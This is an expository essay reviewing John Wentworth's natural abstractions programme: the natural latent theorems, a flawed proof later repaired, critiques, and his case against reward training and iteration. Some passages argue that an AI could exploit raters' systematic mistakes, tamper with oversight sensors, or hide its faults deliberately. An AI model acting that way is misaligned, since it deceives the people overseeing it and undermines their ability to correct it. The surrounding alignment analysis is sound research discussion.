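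In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner turned Wentworth's proof sketch into a formal proof. They also explained that the theorem falls short because it describes only the limit of infinite distance, while most useful concepts matter at ordinary distances. How fast a gear is turning matters to someone a few feet away, but noise erases that information long before it could reach another galaxy. The theorem doesn't specify how good a summary is at a distance of a few feet. Its result also depends on how one arranges the world into a chain.

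### Natural latents

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell spent most of 2023 and 2024 on a replacement that works for finite systems and tolerates errors. Take two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ. In the original definition, Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: P(Λ | X₁, X₂) = P(Λ | X₁) = P(Λ | X₂)

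Mediation means that once you know Λ, neither observable helps you predict the other. Redundancy means that once you have seen either observable, the other adds no information about Λ.

Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and two observers see separate batches of flips. If they knew the bias, neither batch would help predict the other, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. It satisfies redundancy only approximately, because an unlucky batch can mislead an observer. An observer who sees 10 flips and goes with the majority, guessing at random after a tie, misjudges the bias about 2% of the time. With 100 flips, that happens less than once in a billion tries.

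The two batches share the bias, but other candidates fail one of the conditions. The result of the first flip isn't redundant, because the first batch reveals it while the second can only shift the odds to about 80/20. A complete record of both batches satisfies mediation but isn't redundant, since neither observer could reconstruct it alone.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use a stricter form of redundancy, in which each observable alone determines the latent. Their central result is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. To see why, suppose that Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and that one can compute a second latent, Λ′, from either observable alone. Suppose also that, for a given value of Λ, Λ′ is "yes" with probability p and "no" otherwise. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, the answers computed from them are too, and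 they differ with probability 2p(1 − p). But both answers are the value of Λ′ and can never differ, so p must be 0 or 1, which means that Λ determines Λ′.

If two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a natural latent for the same pair of observables, the two latents contain the same information, though the agents may use different names or internal codes for them. Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant, so Bob's determines hers, and by the same argument hers determines his. Even if only Alice's latent is natural, Bob's must contain at least the information in hers, provided it mediates.

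Alice can be sure her latent will be a function of Bob's, whatever latent he chooses, only if hers is natural. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially accounts for everything it shares with X₂, or he could use X₂. So Alice must be able to compute her latent from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

The theorem also holds approximately. If mediation fails by at most ε bits and each redundancy condition fails by at most δ bits, the mediating latent leaves at most ε + 2δ bits of uncertainty about the redundant one. In the paper's example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The majorities nearly always match, and the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. By the theorem, the bias then determines that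 majority to within about 0.12 bits.

The guarantee assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, that they agree on how to divide the world into those two parts, and that each agent's latent explains everything the parts have in common. A natural latent may also not exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine the same quantity and are otherwise independent. Wentworth and Lorell expect the interesting cases to be approximate.

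### The proof that broke

The bias of Carol's coin meets the original definition but not the stricter one. A thousand flips narrow it down only to within a few hundredths, so no batch determines it. A natural latent that meets only the original definition is called stochastic, and one that also meets the stricter definition is called deterministic.

A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) suggested a more everyday example. Suppose the temperature affects whether your mirror fogs up and whether you have goosebumps. Checking either one gives you almost as much information about the temperature as checking both, but you still don't know the exact temperature. The temperature is a stochastic natural latent. The deterministic one is whether the temperature is in the range that fogs the mirror, provided that goosebumps appear over about the same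 range.

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for a proof that an approximate stochastic latent always has a deterministic counterpart that is about as good. Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, but deterministic ones give cleaner guarantees. That August, they thought they had proved it themselves.

It relied on another of their results, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). In the mirror example, resampling means replacing the real temperature with one drawn from those that are likely given the mirror alone. This should do little harm, since your skin gave almost no information about the temperature beyond what the mirror gave. They thought they had proved that the new errors would be at most nine times as large as the old ones.

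About two months later, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold, and then a family of cases in which it grew without limit. The faulty step shrank all the errors toward zero and then used an approximation that works when two probabilities are nearly equal. But the step also shrank the probabilities, so their ratio never approached one. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples in their own numerical tests and had attributed them to rounding. They now thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

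That was too pessimistic. At the end of October, Lorell proved that resampling does work if errors are measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. In August 2026, after about a month of work with AI models, he published a computer-checked proof of the original claim about deterministic latents. It showed that the error can grow by a factor of at most 1,771, and other people, also using AI, soon lowered that bound to 96. The true factor cannot be below about 1.95. Even with the bound of 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees only that there is a deterministic one with an error of at most 0.96 bits, which is nearly as much information as a yes-or-no answer can carry. The guarantee is therefore still too weak for much practical use. The translation theorem in the 2025 paper never relied on resampling, so the mistake did not affect it.

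### What the critics said

Chan and colleagues wrote the most detailed critique of the programme in March 2023, before most of the work on natural latents, when much of the theory consisted of informal sketches. In his 2022 update, Wentworth had mentioned hopefully a theorem about the probability distributions of distant parts, but he told the three critics that its proof was wrong and that the theorem itself had an 80% chance of being false. They rejected his earlier estimate that the core theory was 80% finished.

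Natural latents addressed two of their complaints well. The new definition works for finite systems, and Wentworth and Lorell proved the main theorem formally, with explicit bounds on the errors.

It did much less to address a third complaint, that every definition depends on how one divides a system into variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Each particle's position reveals which side the other is on, so the positions share redundant information. But a physicist can also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in this example those two quantities share no information. The 2025 theorem deals with this by assuming that both agents already agree on the variables X₁ and X₂. That looks like choosing the ontology one level further down, which is the mistake Wentworth warned interpretability researchers about.

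Chan and colleagues also objected that a representation can contain information without making it usable. A well-encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but without the key nobody can feasibly recover it. Two minds could therefore have natural latents with the same content and still be unable to translate between them in practice. In the 2025 update, Wentworth concedes that natural latents determine much more about what information a mind needs than about how the mind represents it.

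No one had proved that selection leads minds to natural abstractions either, or that the abstractions come in separate pieces, or that they are small compared with the systems they summarize. Wentworth had once called a version of the last claim "basically proven", but in reply he admitted that he had been overexcited. He and Lorell have since used natural latents to pick out some separate pieces, such as the individual wires and transistors in a circuit. The grand theorem, which doesn't exist yet, would provide the link to selection.

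Soares reviewed the programme around the same time. He credited Wentworth with good intuitions and a vision for solving the whole problem, but found the technical ideas oversold and underwhelming whenever he looked closely. The broken proofs and the "80% finished" estimate support the charge of overselling. The charge that the ideas were underwhelming is weaker, because the translation theorem is short, general and correct, though it assumes a lot.

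### Whether real minds converge

Chan and colleagues also worried about the lack of experiments. In April, September and December 2021, Wentworth had sounded optimistic about running some soon, but he had still not done a major test of the hypothesis. The evidence for convergence comes mostly from other people. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have a short list of things it might mean. Engineers can merge separately trained networks into one that works. Huh and colleagues concluded in 2024 that modern networks largely converge on common representations.

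The earlier results that Chan and colleagues collected were mixed. Image networks often develop similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order, but Li and colleagues found in 2014 that some features appear in one network but not another. The most awkward result came from Chughtai, Chan and Nanda in 2023, who trained networks to combine the elements of a mathematical group, a task similar to working out the effect of one rotation followed by another. The networks learned different representations, and in different orders, even with the same design and the same sequence of training data.

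This counts against the idea that all networks converge on everything, but less against natural latents, because an abstract task like this has no chaos or distance to erase the details. Similarities between networks are also weak evidence for the theory, since the networks often share designs and training data. A direct test would be to calculate a natural latent from the data, then check whether separately trained networks represent it.

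Even if networks converge on concepts like "tree", they may not converge on the ones that matter most for alignment. A commenter on the 2025 update argued that love, humor and probably consciousness are natural concepts for humans because of how human minds work, and that an AI built differently may not share them. Another reader had made a similar point about the 2023 version, using the word "contamination" as an example. Nobody says that salt contaminated the French fries when it made them taste better, because contamination is bad by definition, and what counts as bad depends on processes in the speaker's brain. Wentworth replied that he expected a first attempt at a theory of meaning to handle such words only partly. He wanted to use it to learn about the structure of concepts, and did not intend to use the result as an alignment target.

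The translation theorem offers a partial answer. Suppose an AI predicts both an audience's laughter and what the comedian will try next. If something about humor can be worked out from either one alone, the AI's model must contain it, however the AI works. But the theorem covers only situations where the AI and people make the same predictions. Natural latents don't address the commenter's main worry, which was that in new situations, what people come to value as they learn and reflect may depend on the design of their minds.

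The same commenter thought the theory jumped from a few examples to a general account, a habit that Francis Bacon criticized in the followers of Aristotle. The definition seemed to lump together things that should be separate, such as a particular tree and the category "tree". The commenter would rather study many individual words closely and generalize slowly. The theorem holds for any two observables that meet its conditions, so it doesn't depend on the examples. But how much of human thought meets those conditions is an empirical question, and the examples of a gas, a coin and a gear are a small sample.

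## 2024 to 2026: A failed test, lower odds and the case against other strategies

### An image editor that didn't work

By late 2023, Wentworth and Lorell had a definition of natural latents that could tolerate errors, so they turned to the theory-practice gap. They wanted to build a product because its users would show them how well the theory worked. *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) describes their first attempt, an image editor. They planned to find natural latents inside a standard image-generating network and let users change them. Similar editors already existed, but Wentworth and Lorell hoped natural latents would match human concepts more closely, so that a user could move one person's head without changing the rest of the picture.

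They tried to "speedrun" the gap by doing the easiest and crudest thing at every step. They thought this would probably fail, but that they would learn something useful if it did. After three to four months, the editor did not work very well and they had learned very little. They now consider the project a pretty major mistake.

The lack of feedback seems worse than the failure. If an editor fails and nobody can tell whether the theory or the shortcuts caused it, nobody can use the result to improve the theory.

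One reader asked how this fitted with Wentworth's 2022 report that a similar calculation worked well on an image network. Wentworth answered that the earlier network was a small one for handwritten digits, and that both experiments had succeeded to about the same degree. In 2022 he had only wanted to move something in the image in a natural way, so the earlier result was weaker evidence than it had sounded. The reader also reminded him of his warning about theory running ahead of practice, and Wentworth said the gap between the two had been about as hard to close as he expected.

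The two spent most of the rest of 2024 on theory. They extended natural latents to Solomonoff inductors, idealized predictors that consider every computer program as a possible explanation of the data. They also spent several weeks on fluid mechanics. Someone who simulates a fluid at several scales has to work out by hand which summary quantities to track, and a theory for finding them automatically might make today's simulators obsolete. By the end of the year that project had produced nothing notable, and they were working on another image generator.

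### Pixels or words

Most interpretability researchers study language models, which Wentworth called a mistake. He wanted to learn which patterns in the world a network picks up, and thought text was a bad place to start because words are already abstractions. If a researcher finds a statistical relationship between "human" and "dog" inside a language model, it is still hard to work out what that implies about actual humans and dogs. With an image generator, the researcher first has to understand the simpler patterns that make up a dog, but can then see directly where dogs tend to be in relation to people.

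One commenter replied that most questions interpretability researchers ask, such as when networks become modular, should have about the same answers for text and images. Wentworth said he cared about whether an AI kills physical humans, not whether something writes the words "kill all the humans". The commenter thought interpretability was far from answering such questions. Wentworth agreed, and blamed the focus on language models. He said researchers were studying the insides of networks without connecting them to the world outside, and he expected making that connection to be much easier with images.

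Another commenter said that images are far messier than text, which comes with much of the useful processing already done. Wentworth considered that processing one of the main things to explain.

Images suit Wentworth's own question, as the first commenter accepted. His case for moving the whole field to images is weaker, because many of the AI systems people most need to understand work with language, and any method developed on images would have to transfer to them. Wentworth worried instead that findings about today's language models would not carry over to later ones. If a future model in effect simulates a society of people talking to one another, its words will affect the world very differently.

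### Why he lost hope in the field

Wentworth's earlier optimism depended heavily on other people. In 2022 he estimated a 40% chance that the field would soon converge on decoding networks. By December 2024 he had largely given up on a shared paradigm and put the chance of a good outcome at "definitely below 50%".

He and Lorell now expected to do more of the work themselves. Their impression was that they would have to become three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. Wentworth's impression was also that working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive, so he thought a second gain of that size was plausible, especially if they could get regular feedback from experiments. The image editor had been their attempt to get that feedback.

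A few days before the update, Wentworth published *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It* (2024), which set out what he thought had gone wrong in the field. It opens with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that's where the light is. Wentworth thought most alignment researchers were doing the same, choosing problems they could make progress on over ones that might decide whether humanity survives. He apologized for not arguing the point and referred readers to earlier essays.

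He gave two main causes, one of which is selection. In his example, Alice, a new researcher, spends a few months on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows when people can't check its answers. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. Bob works on AI debate and has small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Over time, the field fills with people like Bob. Companies select ideas in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI tends to adopt the safety theory that leaves the most room for racing.

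The other cause is that people flinch from hard problems. Carol works on the same problem as Alice and realizes that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to do without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. She then justifies this, for example by telling herself that the easier version is still useful progress.

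Wentworth blamed recruitment for much of this. Most newcomers had arrived through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He thought typical science undergraduates lacked the skills to make progress on the hard problems, which required roughly the skills of a physics postdoc. He later explained that he mainly meant physicists' broad knowledge of applied mathematics, from which they can borrow tools. He wanted to recruit such people into a community mostly separate from the existing field, and saw ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as a start.

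The alignment researcher Leo Gao replied in the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment* that people had once dismissed neural networks in the same way. Some language researchers had insisted that the networks only matched surface patterns and therefore weren't progress toward real intelligence. Gao added that most work in any field is bad. Wentworth accepted this, but said that in alignment the bad work was also the most popular. Gao answered that popularity had been a poor guide in AI too, since the scaling laws paper went almost unnoticed when it appeared but turned out to be very important.

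Wentworth then conceded that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems of alignment if there were about ten times as much time as there seemed to be. His complaint about the work was therefore mostly that it was too slow.

Other critics were harsher. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped organize ILIAD, wrote a parody about a physicist called John who dismisses work he hasn't followed closely. A later reviewer said that Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The reviewer also said that much "streetlighting" was a sensible preference for tractable problems. Another commenter said the essay avoided a central difficulty of theoretical work: researchers get little feedback on whether they are heading toward anything useful. The image editor is a good example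 of this.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, liked the essay but suggested another cause. In her view, when MIRI essentially declared defeat, many people concluded that any approach like MIRI's was doomed.

Wentworth's selection story is plausible, and even the hostile reviewer agreed that companies have an incentive to believe alignment is easy. But Wentworth admits that a field under this pressure would drift toward easy problems whether or not they were the right ones. Theorists are under the same pressure, since a theorem is also a tangible result and is easier to produce than a working image editor.

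### Reward training and iteration

Wentworth had given short versions of his arguments against the popular strategies in *The Plan − 2023 Version*. The most common strategy is to train a model on people's ratings of its answers. This is a form of alignment by default, which he had given about a 10% chance in 2020. He still expected the network to have a concept of what people want, but he didn't trust the ratings.

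He worried that people's mistakes follow patterns. Suppose someone believes she loves her high-powered job, though it makes her miserable. She gives an AI good ratings whenever it helps her take on more work. To predict her ratings well, the AI has to predict her mistake. If it then aims for high ratings, it will keep helping her take on more work. Collecting more of her ratings won't fix this, because they all contain the same error.

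Rohin Shah, the DeepMind researcher who had objected to retargeting, was more hopeful in the discussion of Wentworth's postmortem. He thought it plausible that dangerous misalignment doesn't arise by default, and that models never come to exploit the systematic mistakes in people's supervision. People could then direct even a very capable model by changing its prompt. Wentworth's argument shows that a model which learned the ratings perfectly and maximized them would go wrong, but not that ordinary training produces such a model. Still, Shah was describing only a possibility, and relying on it would be risky.

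Wentworth also argued against relying on iteration, in which developers release a system, find its faults, fix them and repeat. Nobody fixes a problem they haven't noticed, he argued, and people who missed it ten times will probably miss it again. An AI might also hide its faults deliberately, or improve so fast that there is only one chance to get it right. He added that developers will solve the problems iteration can fix without outside help, so anyone who wants to improve humanity's chances should work on the rest.

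One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* thought people often declare iteration hopeless because they "stopped at the first apparent hurdle". The commenter would give up on approaches such as debate if a theorem ruled them out, but thought the known theoretical objections didn't rule out a patchwork of partial solutions. This is a fair reply, because Wentworth's argument shows where extra work is most valuable but not how many dangerous problems iteration would leave unsolved. He also accepted that new ways of detecting problems could make more of them solvable by iteration, and much of the work he criticizes tries to provide such methods.

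He thought combining the strategies would make things worse. Training on ratings rewards a model for hiding problems, which makes iteration less effective. This training also makes the model a worse research assistant, so he would rather use one trained only to predict.

### Reasoning models and research done by AI

How much alignment research people will need to hand to AI depends on how much time is left. In *The Plan − 2024 Update*, Wentworth's forecast depended on whether reasoning models would reach "criticality", meaning that they could improve themselves autonomously and in more than narrow ways. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, work through a problem at length before answering.

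His median guess was that they wouldn't and that the excitement about them was very overblown, though he was not very confident. In that case, he expected AGI to need another breakthrough on the scale of the transformer and to take about ten years. He also thought an AI winter, a slump in interest and funding, was likely within a year or so. If the excitement was justified, he expected criticality in two to three years.

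The winter did not come. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicted that coding agents would quickly take over in early 2026, and *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says this was correct. Wentworth's median guess about how useful these models would become therefore looks wrong. One commenter on his postmortem predicted more accurately that reasoning models would work well wherever answers are easy to check, as in programming and mathematics.

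Criticality requires more than a coding agent that can do much of an engineer's work. The system must be able to improve itself across the board without anyone directing it, and no developer had publicly demonstrated such a system by early December 2026. Wentworth's shorter forecast runs until December 2027, so it could still come true. A commenter on the 2025 update suggested a middle case, in which progress continues but criticality is still about five years away. Wentworth's two-branch forecast left out this case, which fits the public record better than his longer branch does.

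Reasoning models also revived the argument about search. Thane Ruthenis found it ironic that Shah had called search inefficient, given how much computing power companies were now using for it. Shah stood by his view, saying that getting better results by thinking longer is very different from having an explicit goal inside the system that someone could replace. Retargeting needs such a goal, so the success of these models doesn't show that retargeting would work.

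Wentworth thought that if time was short, any good outcome would probably require handing a lot of alignment research to AI. But he expected the main limit to be people's understanding. He compared them to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular, some in green ink and some transparent. A better expert would hardly help this client, who needs to understand lines well enough to ask for something else. Wentworth therefore planned to keep working on foundations until very late, even if AGI was close.

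Lorell's August 2026 proof about deterministic latents, which he found with the help of AI models, tests this argument on Wentworth's own subject. It supports the view that people can use AI for research they would struggle to do themselves. Because a computer checked the proof, Lorell did not have to rely on the models' judgement or his own. But he and Wentworth had already worked out what to prove, and no computer can check whether a mathematical definition of human values is the right one.

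### Looking for the next foothold

By the end of 2025, the main focus had moved beyond natural latents. *The Plan − 2025 Update* compares them to a foothold on a climb, with the next foothold still to be found. Wentworth and Lorell saw two ways to look for it.

In the territory-first approach, researchers study physical systems to find which summaries suit them, as energy suits a gas. In the mind-first approach, they train networks of several designs on images or video of the real world, then look for what the networks represent in common. Ideally, they would learn how networks store patterns without knowing in advance what the patterns are. They could then read natural abstractions out of any trained network. Wentworth considered the mind-first approach less developed.

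Most of the gaps he named are on the territory side. Besides leaving open how a mind represents a summary, natural latents don't supply the laws that connect the quantities in it. For example, they may identify voltage and current as the quantities that matter in a circuit without giving the law that relates them. There is also no good way to go from a summary back to the details. Filling in a small patch of a picture of an oak takes more than the summary "healthy oak", because the patch has to fit the pixels around it. The surrounding pixels also have to be realistic, and Wentworth did not know how to generate them.

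He also wondered why so many technical diagrams consist of parts connected by lines, and whether every high-level description could take that form. One commenter thought such diagrams are common because people can't keep track of many interacting causes. A diagram explaining why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C would need a vast number of arrows, so chemists run a simulation instead. If this is right, the diagrams reflect the limits of human minds, and an AI may have no use for them.

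Wentworth's main tool on the mind side was singular learning theory, which gives a precise form to the idea that training favours wide basins. Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, and its error is a² + b². The settings with an error below ε form a disc of area πε. If the error is a² alone, b can vary freely within its range, and these settings form a strip with an area proportional to √ε. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the disc by a factor of 100 but the strip by a factor of only 10. In general, the volume of settings with an error below ε shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ, the learning coefficient, which is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip.

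The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which considers every possible setting and weighs it by how well it fits the data. With n data points, such a learner favours the solution with the lowest value of approximately

nL + λ log n

where L is the average error per data point. An older formula, the Bayesian information criterion, uses half the number of parameters in place of λ, as if every parameter were pinned down. Wentworth had noted in 2023 that it works badly for models with many parameters, which is where the newer theory is supposed to do well. By 2025 he thought singular learning theory, or something like it, was probably necessary, though it doesn't explain how a network represents its environment.

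The commenter who had pointed out that real training takes small local steps thought that was probably wrong, since such training can miss a very wide basin if the way in is narrow. The commenter's example was a puzzle in which a network sees a string of zeros and ones and must report whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of ones. A guess at the subset that is wrong in just one place does no better than chance, so nothing steers training from a close guess toward the right answer. The commenter still considered the theory a good tutorial for the harder case of local training. The objection matters for the mind-first approach because what a network represents may depend on the route training took as well as on the world.

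The commenter who had compared Wentworth to the followers of Aristotle also complained that Wentworth was making little progress relative to his own estimates. Another reader thought that at least 10,000 people in history had contributed as much as Wentworth to our understanding of concepts, and that asking for the formula for good concepts was like asking for the formula for a strong economy. The first commenter strongly disagreed with that number and ranked Wentworth third among thinkers on the philosophy of alignment.

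Wentworth's own schedule supports the complaint about pace. In 2021 he privately allowed about three years for the core concepts, until the end of 2024. A year after that date, he called the search for the next foothold "wide open". He had not posted an update for 2026 by early December.
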